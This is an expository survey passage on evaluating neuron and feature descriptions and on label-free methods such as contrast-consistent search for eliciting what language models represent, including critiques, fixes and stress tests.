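Pixel-level labels are expensive, and many units have only one value per image. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, introduced a method called INVERT that needs only a yes-or-no label for each image. They score a unit f by the AUROC from the previous section, also called AUC, with the unit in place of a probe:

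d(f, c) = #{(x, y) : c(x) = 0, c(y) = 1, f(x) < f(y)} / (#{x : c(x) = 0} · #{y : c(y) = 1}).

This score requires no activation threshold. INVERT also uses beam search to find formulas.

Narrow concepts usually score highest. For one neuron in the image classifier ResNet18, the formula "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covers 0.3% of the images and has an AUC of 0.96. When Bykov and colleagues required formulas to cover at least 1% of the images, the best one described public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82.

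INVERT gives a p-value for each match, which tests whether the unit's values differ between images with and without the concept. This is a fairly weak safeguard. With 50 positive images among 50,000, an AUC of 0.58 is enough to pass at the 5% level. The p-value is also valid only if the researcher picked the concept beforehand, but INVERT searches 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories. For a unit unrelated to any of them, about 74 would pass by chance.

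A better check uses output neurons, whose correct labels are known. INVERT picked the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons in three image classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. On two networks that produce a map for each class, both methods were right at least 95% of the time. Much of the gap on the classifiers probably arises because their outputs have no map for Network Dissection to use.

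### Descriptions from a language model

All these methods depend on a fixed list of labelled concepts. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) replaced the labels with a model trained on both images and text, which can score how well an image matches any phrase. It labelled every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

For language models, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write the descriptions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the procedure in three steps:

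1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts of 64 tokens that strongly activate a neuron, and writes a description.
2. A language model reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts.
3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

The second step turns the description into a concept function c(x), the value the simulating model predicts from the description. A low score can therefore mean a bad description, a bad simulation or a unit that no short phrase fits. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses this correlation, on held-out text, for neurons that respond to several things.

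Even the high scores may be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL activated on all and only the inputs that fit their descriptions, and found high error rates even for the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about.

### A common form for the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that evaluations from 19 studies share one form, which they call NeuronEval. For a unit k, a description t and a probing dataset of n inputs, it has three parts:

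- The activation vector aₖ lists the unit's value on each input.
- The concept vector cₜ lists how far the concept is present in each input. Its values can come from labels, human raters or a model.
- The score s(aₖ, cₜ) compares the two lists.

Some scores first convert one or both vectors to 0s and 1s, for example by setting the top 0.5% of activations to 1. Studies also differ in whether an entry stands for a whole input, a pixel or a token, and in which dataset they use. Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring a description on different inputs from those used to write it. A unit in this framework can be any function that assigns one number to each input, so a concept direction counts too.

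Their example is a "pets" neuron and six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the one for "animal" is all 1s. Let A be the number of inputs on which the unit is active, C the number with the concept, and B the number with both. The scores are then

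recall = B/A, precision = B/C, IoU = B/(A + C − B).

| Description | A | C | B | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for "animal", which is too broad, and precision is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Of the three measures, only IoU ranks "pet" above the other concepts.

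These names can be confusing when we start from a concept, because Oikarinen and colleagues treat the unit as the truth and the description as the prediction. If we are looking for a dog detector and treat the label "dog" as the truth instead, the pets neuron has a recall of 1, because it is active on every dog, and a precision of 0.67, because one of the three pictures that activate it shows a cat. IoU and correlation are the same whichever one we treat as the truth.

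Bau and colleagues showed raters only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which amounts to measuring recall. Raters might accept "animal" for the pets neuron because they would never see the bear, an animal that doesn't activate it.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. Both start with the correct concept vector for a unit and damage it:

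- The missing-labels test changes each 1 in the concept vector to 0 with probability ½, which makes the concept too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds 1s at random until there are about twice as many, which makes the concept too broad.

A reliable metric's score should fall in both cases. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units. The tests used real units from vision and language models and simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly.

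Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity (correlation without subtracting the means), AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), IoU, and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). Two more were borderline, and the other 11 failed.

Most failures involve rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 10,000 inputs and a unit is active on exactly those 10. The next table shows how the unit's scores change if we remove 5 correct labels or add 10 wrong ones.

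| Score | Correct labels | 5 labels missing | 10 extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC with the concept as the truth, ties counting half | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the inputs have neither the concept nor an active unit. The AUC, which INVERT uses, hardly falls when half the labels are missing, because the five inputs that lost their labels are a tiny share of the negatives. This helps explain why Bykov and colleagues had to impose a minimum size on their concepts.

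However, correlation fails when half the excerpts are the unit's most activating ones and half are random, the sampling method Bills and colleagues used to save computation. In the example above, 25 random inputs would include one of the ten wrongly labelled inputs only about 2.5% of the time, so the score would rarely show that the description was too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why descriptions with very high scores turned out to have many errors.

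Passing both tests is necessary but doesn't show that a metric is good. Oikarinen and colleagues also took units with known concepts and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores close to 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and AUPRC at 0.84. IoU and F1 both scored 0.81, barely above the 0.80 for precision, which fails the missing-labels test. Correlation on the mixed sample scored only 0.66. Correlation over a representative set of inputs seems the best default, especially since cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

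### How the test items affect the score

A good metric doesn't help much if the test items are badly chosen. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored sparse autoencoder features in two language models while varying the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. For predicted activations in the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance, against less than 7% for the autoencoder. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Anyone who picks a feature for its top score should therefore retest it on a new sample.

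The test items can also make it possible to answer correctly without using the description. In a test called fuzzing, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Within a run, the passages that did not activate the feature all had the same number of marks, usually more than the passages that did. A rule that was given this number and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

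This doesn't show that the language models relied on the marks, and Chen found no evidence that published rankings were wrong. When Chen cut passages at random places to remove the clues to position, one scorer's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.33 with the true activations, compared with 0.01 for shuffled descriptions. The descriptions do contain real information, but measuring how much of a score comes from them requires a baseline of this kind.

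### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of most units inside a network, and published human explanations aren't a reliable substitute. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* when they tried to replicate six studies with an AI agent. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but the component attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 new examples. The agent's language model also appeared to have memorized at least one of the published results.

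In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by building more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. Some compute with numbers or rearrange strings. Others measure how strongly a word relates to a hidden topic, or look up a fact, sometimes with an exception, as in "the capital of a country, unless it is in Asia". An interpreter can run a function on inputs but can't see how it works.

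For numeric functions and some tests on strings, the interpreter had to write code that reproduced the output. For the other tests, a second language model read the interpreter's description and picked which of three examples fitted it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 was the best interpreter tested:

| Functions | Test | GPT-4 choosing its own inputs | GPT-4 starting from given examples |
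|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code | 33% | not tested |
| Strings | Code | 23% | not tested |
| Strings | Description | 82% | not tested |
| Topics | Description | 56% | 89% |
| Facts | Description | 78% | 92% |

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which are no help in identifying a function that detects arachnids. It also often found the general rule but missed the exceptions. A description of a real unit could easily fail in the same way if it is based on a few strongly activating inputs.

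GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer benchmarks use networks whose components have known roles. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers trained to implement known programs, and annotated the roles of 163 components. Their agent could intervene on a component as well as observe it. Even with recent models, it was better at describing whole circuits than individual components. With the best language model for each measure, it assigned 79% of components to the right one of five roles, where always guessing the most common role would have scored 44%, and described 83% of the overall tasks correctly, but its descriptions of individual components scored at most 0.59 out of 1.

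In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help an agent predict a model's behaviour. They trained 720 language models to follow known decision rules and gave the agent ten of each model's decisions, with or without a tool's output. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features did not reliably improve them.

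### Concepts spread over several units

The main objection to matching concepts with units is that a network can represent a concept without giving it its own unit, as the toy layer does with truth. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units, and said that they were measuring how well a layer separates concepts, not how much information it carries. So a close match on held-out inputs is good evidence that a layer represents a concept, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

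One response is to make the network's own neurons easier to match. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) lets only a few neurons be active at once during training. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description and used it to classify 20 held-out examples, with an overall accuracy of 0.866. This was 43% higher than for an equally capable ordinary network, which implies an accuracy of about 0.61 for that network. Guessing would give 0.5.

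The more common response is to keep the network but match concepts to the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of to neurons. This reintroduces a fitting step, although the autoencoder is fitted without using the concept being tested. Many of these features are also active on very few inputs, and accuracy and AUC are least informative for such features.

A learned set of features may also group inputs differently from the concept. If it has one feature for dogs and another for cats, neither matches "pet" well. In the six-picture example, their IoUs with "pet" are 0.67 and 0.33. Joining them with OR gives a perfect match, but then the researcher is again looking for a combination of units.

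## Searching without labels for the relations a concept satisfies

Probing and unit matching require somebody to supply the concept's values, and for some concepts nobody can do this reliably. A language model may contain information that its users lack about whether a statement is true, and nobody can look up how much an agent values an outcome. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labelled examples for a task at which language models are far better than people. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set.

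People often do know how a concept's values must relate to each other. For example, they know that exactly one of the two whale sentences is true. A third family of methods uses such relations instead of labels.

### Writing a concept as a set of equations

Hänni set out the general idea in an essay of 2022–23, on behalf of a team of six. It treats a concept as a function c, as McGrath and colleagues did for chess, but doesn't assume that anyone can compute c. The search has three steps:

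1. Choose one or more concepts and list the relations that their values must satisfy.
2. Turn each relation into a loss term, which is zero when the relation holds and grows as it fails.
3. Search the network's features for an assignment, one feature per concept, that makes the total loss small.

A label, such as the statement that c has the value 1 on a certain input, is also a relation, and a search that uses only labels is the labelled probing described earlier. Hänni therefore places the methods on a scale by how many relations they need. If a handful of general relations is enough to identify a concept among the network's features, the concept must be natural to the network. Finding it with thousands of labels is much weaker evidence that it is natural.

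Hänni compares the search to Ramsification, a philosophical technique for giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. Suppose a theory says that electrons have charge, that charged things tickle, and that electrons cause lightning. Ramsification gives "electron" and "charge" whatever meanings make these sentences as true as possible. Some contrived meaning will usually fit the sentences well, so Hänni allows only meanings that correspond to features of a trained network, which the network presumably learned because they were useful.

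| Concept | Relation | What else satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a statement | p(A) = p(A and B) + p(A and not B) | Anybody else's coherent probabilities |
| Preference between two lotteries | The axioms of rational choice, such as transitivity | Ranking lotteries by the expected value of any quantity at all |
| Energy of a physical system | Constant over time, but different between systems | Momentum, or a sum of conserved quantities |
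| Value of a situation to a planner | Equal to the highest value among the available next situations | A feature that is the same everywhere |

The last column shows the main difficulty, which Hänni acknowledges for preferences and conserved quantities. To find a network's own preferences, researchers might first have to prompt or retrain it so that those preferences stand out from everything else it could calculate about a lottery.

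The essay proposed a research programme. The team had not yet run any of the new experiments in it, and Hänni warned that the framework might lead to nothing in practice. The essay's only worked example with results came from an earlier paper on truth.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) describes a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS turns each yes-or-no question q into a contrast pair, made of x⁺, which is q followed by "Yes", and x⁻, which is q followed by "No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false, but CCS doesn't require anyone to know which.

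The two texts also differ in a more obvious way, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues normalise the two groups separately. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

They then fit a linear probe whose output p(x), between 0 and 1, should be the probability that x is true. The loss for each question has two terms:

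- consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs ½ would satisfy it, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is small when either probability is near 0. The confidence term alone wouldn't work, because a probe that always outputs 0 makes it zero. Together, the two terms still slightly favour low outputs. If the probe had to return a constant k, the loss would be (2k − 1)² + k², which is smallest at k = 0.4, not ½. Later work corrects this by including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum.

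The probe answers "yes" to a question if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) exceeds ½. But the loss doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, so the probe's answers may be reversed. Burns and colleagues scored both the original and reversed answers against the labels and kept the better result. This adds little to the measured accuracy. With 400 balanced test questions, it would raise the average for random guessing from 50% to about 52%.

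They tested six language models on ten datasets, covering topics such as film reviews, story endings and common-sense reasoning. The averages exclude one model, T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, adjusted to half yes and half no | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Top principal component of the differences within pairs | 70.1% |
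| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

The probe beat the adjusted answers by four points on average, but most of that advantage came from T5, where the gain was 12.7 points. The gain averaged less than two points for the other four models, one of which did worse with the probe. Logistic regression scored 12.5 points higher than the probe, which shows that the activations held a good deal of linearly readable information that the search didn't find.

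Burns and colleagues hoped to recover knowledge even when a model's output is false. They put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which made one model, UnifiedQA, answer less accurately (70.9%, down from 80.4%). The probe's accuracy was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This is suggestive but hard to interpret, because correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may just have been unfamiliar to the model. When they took activations from the later half of UnifiedQA instead, the probe's accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

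There was better evidence that the direction wasn't specific to one dataset. A probe fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, about as well as probes fitted to each dataset separately.

### Any yes-or-no property has zero loss

The case for CCS was that few features other than truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself provides no such filter. Let h(q) be any property of the questions with values 0 and 1, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Choose the probe p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). Then

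consistency: [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0,

confidence: min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two is always 0.

The average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is h(q), so the probe achieves the lowest possible loss while answering each question with the value of the arbitrary property h. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such properties, and only one of them matches the correct answer to every question.

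A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. It shows that any probe can be changed to give any desired set of yes-or-no answers at exactly the same loss. On each question where the original probe disagrees with the desired answer, the new probe replaces both outputs p with 1 − p. This only reverses the sign of the quantity squared in the consistency term, so that term stays the same, as does the corrected confidence term.

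These theorems allow the probe to be any function of the text, whereas CCS allows only a weighted sum of activations, which may not be able to express the number of letters in a question. The CCS loss excludes features that have the same value on both texts of a pair. Among the features that differ, which one CCS finds depends on what the network represents prominently, and Farquhar and colleagues see no theoretical reason why this should be truth.

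### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see what the method finds in practice. They also tested two simpler methods on the differences within pairs. PCA takes the direction of greatest variation, and k-means divides the differences into two clusters. They fitted each method from 50 random starting points, using three language models: Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions).

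In the first experiment, each pair of texts asked about the sentiment of a film review. Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review. With Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods fell to about 50% accuracy on sentiment. PCA and k-means instead predicted the inserted word well, and a large share of the CCS probes predicted it perfectly. Logistic regression with labels still recovered the sentiment, so the model's activations did contain that information.

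The effect depended on the model and the dataset. On a dataset about the topics of short texts, PCA and k-means still found the correct answer in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes also found the word.

The second experiment was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everybody copies, and randomly included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or the opposite. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. One mention was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL needed about five. However, the probes may not have found anything about Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, they could simply detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end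 of the text.

A third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. In the examples at the start of the prompt, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies and the right one for other topics. The other unsupervised methods stayed accurate, as did all the methods on T5-FLAN-XXL. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this result on three other models. They also found that stated opinions affected probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

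### Why normalisation leaves the inserted word

When CCS finds "Banana", its probe detects a combination of the inserted word and the appended answer. A feature that detects only the word fails the consistency term, because both texts of a pair contain the word and the feature has the same value on both.

Let s be 1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let u be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product s·u is 1 when "positive" appears with "Banana" or "negative" appears with "Shed", and −1 otherwise. This is an exclusive-or, like the property "exactly one of c and d" in the toy layer.

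| Appended answer | Inserted word | s before normalisation | s after | u, before and after | s·u, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | Banana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| negative | Banana | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| positive | Shed | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| negative | Shed | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Normalisation subtracts the average over all texts with the same appended answer. This reduces s to zero, because s is constant among those texts. But s·u averages zero among both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. Since s·u has opposite values on the two texts of every pair, it also satisfies the consistency term, and a probe that reads it outputs the inserted word as its answer to each question.

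Truth has the same form, because the text is true exactly when s·a is 1, where a is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Neither the loss nor the normalisation can distinguish s·a from s·u.

As in the toy layer, a linear probe can find s·u only if the network gives this combination its own direction. Laurito and colleagues assume that networks do this, citing earlier observations. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) gives an example, using statements about which country a city is in, with and without "not". In Llama-2-7b, it found three directions at right angles: one for whether the statement is true, one for whether it would be true without the "not", and one for the "not" itself. The first is an exclusive-or of the other two. A direction for truth is obviously useful to a network, but it is less clear why a network would have one for the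 combination of "positive" and "Banana".

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalisation. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels s, s·u and truth but leaves u. They then cluster the pairs by these averages and normalise each cluster separately. Within a "Banana" cluster, u is always 1, so s·u equals s, and subtracting the average for each appended answer removes both.

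| Accuracy with Mistral-7B | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words, PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's stated opinion, CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's stated opinion, PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The large gains with random words support the explanation above. But the method relies on the assumption that the averages carry no information about the right answer. If the pairs formed clusters according to the sentiment of the review, a would be constant within each cluster, and the same subtraction would remove the information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say the assumption seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

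Cluster normalisation also doesn't help when the prompt changes which answers the model represents. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With cluster normalisation, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. The probe may be detecting the model's prediction of what such a professor would say. In that case there is no inserted word whose effect cluster normalisation could remove.

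### What the negation relation contributes

In the original experiments, PCA was only about one point less accurate than CCS. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. Laurito and colleagues give a simple explanation. For a given direction, let X be the value of φ̃(x⁺) along it and Y the value of φ̃(x⁻). Both average zero after normalisation, so

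Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which means the probe is confident. The last is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which means the probe is consistent. PCA on the differences therefore selects for the same two properties as the CCS loss.

Schouten and Bloem measured the contribution of each term of the loss on five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with both terms, from 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. The consistency relation, which motivated the method, was therefore of little use by itself. Many directions satisfy it trivially because the activations hardly vary along them. The confidence term steers the search towards directions with high variation, and this variation often comes from truth when the inputs are contrast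 pairs.

They therefore looked for directions where the two texts have opposite values relative to how much the activations vary overall. Let X⁺ and X⁻ be tables with one row of normalised activations for each text. One version of their method solves

(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)v = λv

and takes the direction v with the most negative λ. Along this direction, the products of the two values in each pair have the most negative total. The equation has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point.

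The new method matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and elsewhere scored between CCS's best and worst runs. PCA did much worse than both on three datasets when Schouten and Bloem read activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself. It scored 51% to 56%, compared with 93% to 99% for the new method and 92% to 98% for a typical CCS run. In these cases, some other difference between the texts varied more than truth did. The negation relation helped because requiring opposite values excluded that difference.

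The values of λ also show how many such directions a dataset contains. Ideally, only one stands out. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two stood out, and CCS usually did little better than guessing. The first direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, such as guests who were gracious from guests who went hungry. The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best of 30 CCS runs. The values of λ don't show what each direction represents, so Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples and use labels to find out.

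### Where labels still enter

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines where such a method still uses labels. The method pairs true completions of a sentence with false ones and takes the main direction of the differences dᵢ between their activations. That direction depends only on the sum of the products dᵢdᵢᵀ. Swapping the true and false statements in a pair changes dᵢ to −dᵢ but leaves the product the same, so scrambling the labels within pairs would give the same direction. Someone must still know the correct completion to write each pair, and labels are also needed to decide which end of the direction means "true" and to score the result. Contrast pairs made by appending "Yes" and "No" can be written without knowing the correct answer, but they still need labels for the other two steps.

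Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, use a different relation, which is that a model's judgement of an input should stay the same whatever answer format it is told to use. They compare activations for the same input under different instructions, such as to answer "Yes" or "No" or to answer "A" or "B". The differences show which directions concern only how to express the judgement. There are few of these directions, typically about eight. If the columns of E are these directions and w is the weight vector of a linear probe, then (I − EEᵀ)w is the probe with their influence removed.

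Jang and colleagues fitted w while asking models whether a proposed answer was correct, and then asked whether it was incorrect. The original probe's AUROC on the negated question was 0.650. Removing the subspace raised it to 0.802, compared with 0.805 for a probe fitted directly to the negated question. For judgements of whether a response was safe, removing the subspace raised AUROC from 0.480 to 0.891. Finding the subspace requires no labels for the judgement, but fitting w requires benchmark labels or, in some tests, the model's own answers. Here the relation is used to repair a probe that already works under one instruction, which is easier than finding a concept from scratch.

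### Stress tests on more realistic data

Most of these methods did well on balanced datasets of clear-cut questions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested them under worse conditions. The methods included CCS, PCA, combinations of many probes, and methods that prompt the model repeatedly with its own earlier answers. The researchers also tried probes trained with labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers, hoping the probes would also work on harder tasks.

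The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B on data in which another feature competed with the one the prompt asked about:

- **School maths problems (GSM8K).** The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one of them, picked at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually cost less than 5 points, and a change of tense less than 2.
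- **Political statements (LIAR).** The prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct. Except for combinations of PCA directions, every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.
- **Online comments (Civil Comments).** The prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Nearly every method's answers matched whether it was toxic at least as well.

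The LIAR and Civil Comments results are more worrying because political leaning and toxicity were already in the data, not inserted for the experiment. The prompt also named the concept to look for. Cluster normalisation had worked well against random words but gave no appreciable improvement against the professor's opinion.

Unbalanced data are another problem. If every claim in the training set is correct, "Yes" is always the true answer, and normalisation should remove truth along with the word. CCS and PCA did get worse on maths problems when all the training solutions were correct. But they did as well as before, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect, so the argument doesn't predict the results very well. A harder task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on at least 99% safe examples. Only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an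 AUROC of 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama but 0.67 with the smaller one.

The last test mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but the methods' scores were about as confident for the opinions as for the maths. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in a summary of the work that one prompting method classified all politically liberal answers as correct.

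No method was reliable across all the tests, not even the methods that combined unlabelled hard questions with labelled easy ones. These methods are meant for situations where nobody has labels to check the result, so a probe that had found political leaning could be mistaken for a truth probe until it failed badly.

### What richer relations could add

Negation is one of the weakest relations that truth satisfies. Hänni proposed adding the rules for "and", "or" and "if", and Burns and colleagues listed further constraints as future work. Negation links each of the statements A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" only to its own opposite, so it allows all 16 ways of labelling the four true or false. The rules for "and" and "or" leave 4, one for each combination of values for A and B. Labels based on randomly inserted words would usually break these rules.

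The rules can also be used to decide, without labels, which end of the direction means "true". Suppose A is true and B is false. A probe with every answer reversed would label "A and B" true and A false, which the rule for "and" forbids. Burns and colleagues suggest using conjunctions in this way.

But logic can't determine the values of A and B themselves. For 1,000 independent facts, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments obey every logical rule. Farquhar and colleagues expect a network to represent many of them, because predicting text well requires keeping track of what different people believe. The beliefs of a political group or a superstitious character can be as coherent as the network's own. Farquhar and colleagues report that Burns earlier suggested few features would obey these rules, so researchers could list them all and identify the right one. They disagree, but they base their argument on what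 would be useful to a network, not on a count of the features it contains.

A few labels would narrow the choice. Hänni compares adding labels such as "2 + 2 = 4 is true" to adding facts about the world to a theory that otherwise requires only coherence. These labels would rule out any character who gets easy questions wrong, but not one who gets those right and is wrong about the hard questions that made the search necessary.

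Stricter relations also carry a risk. A real network's beliefs may not be coherent, so a search that requires coherence could favour the beliefs of an imagined perfect reasoner over the network's own. The ambiguity of ordinary language increases this risk. For a prompt such as "Suppose A. Then B", the model might estimate the probability of B given A, of A and B together, or of "if A then B", and each obeys different equations. Hänni therefore suggests starting with less ambiguous sentences, such as combinations of claims about the heights of famous buildings.

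Canavan and colleagues list richer relations as one of the ideas they didn't test. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* did test one, though on the model's outputs instead of its activations. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. To show the method's limits, its authors invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method failed, as intended. A preference for the sun is consistent, but it has nothing to do with the model's idea of a good poem, and a preference for any other word would have been just as consistent.

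## Proving that a concept can be recovered

A search for consistent features can find the wrong concept, and so can a probe when a confounder predicts the labels. Some researchers therefore consider a high score weak evidence by itself, because other features might have scored just as well. They start by stating assumptions about how the data arose and proving that, under those assumptions, only the right concept could have produced such a score.

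Researchers try to prove identifiability, which means that the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. The assumptions are usually about latent factors, the variables that supposedly generated the data, such as an object's position in an image.

### Two factors and a rotation

Imagine pictures of a ball that vary only in brightness, z₁, and size, z₂. The two factors are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A network layer represents them with one neuron each. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

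u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new variables each have variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. Because they are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the points about the origin doesn't change their distribution.

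No label-free method can determine from these points which axes are brightness and size, however many pictures there are. Choosing the wrong axes would matter, because u has a correlation of only 0.71 with brightness (r² = 0.5). The sum and difference neurons in the toy layer had the same r² with truth.

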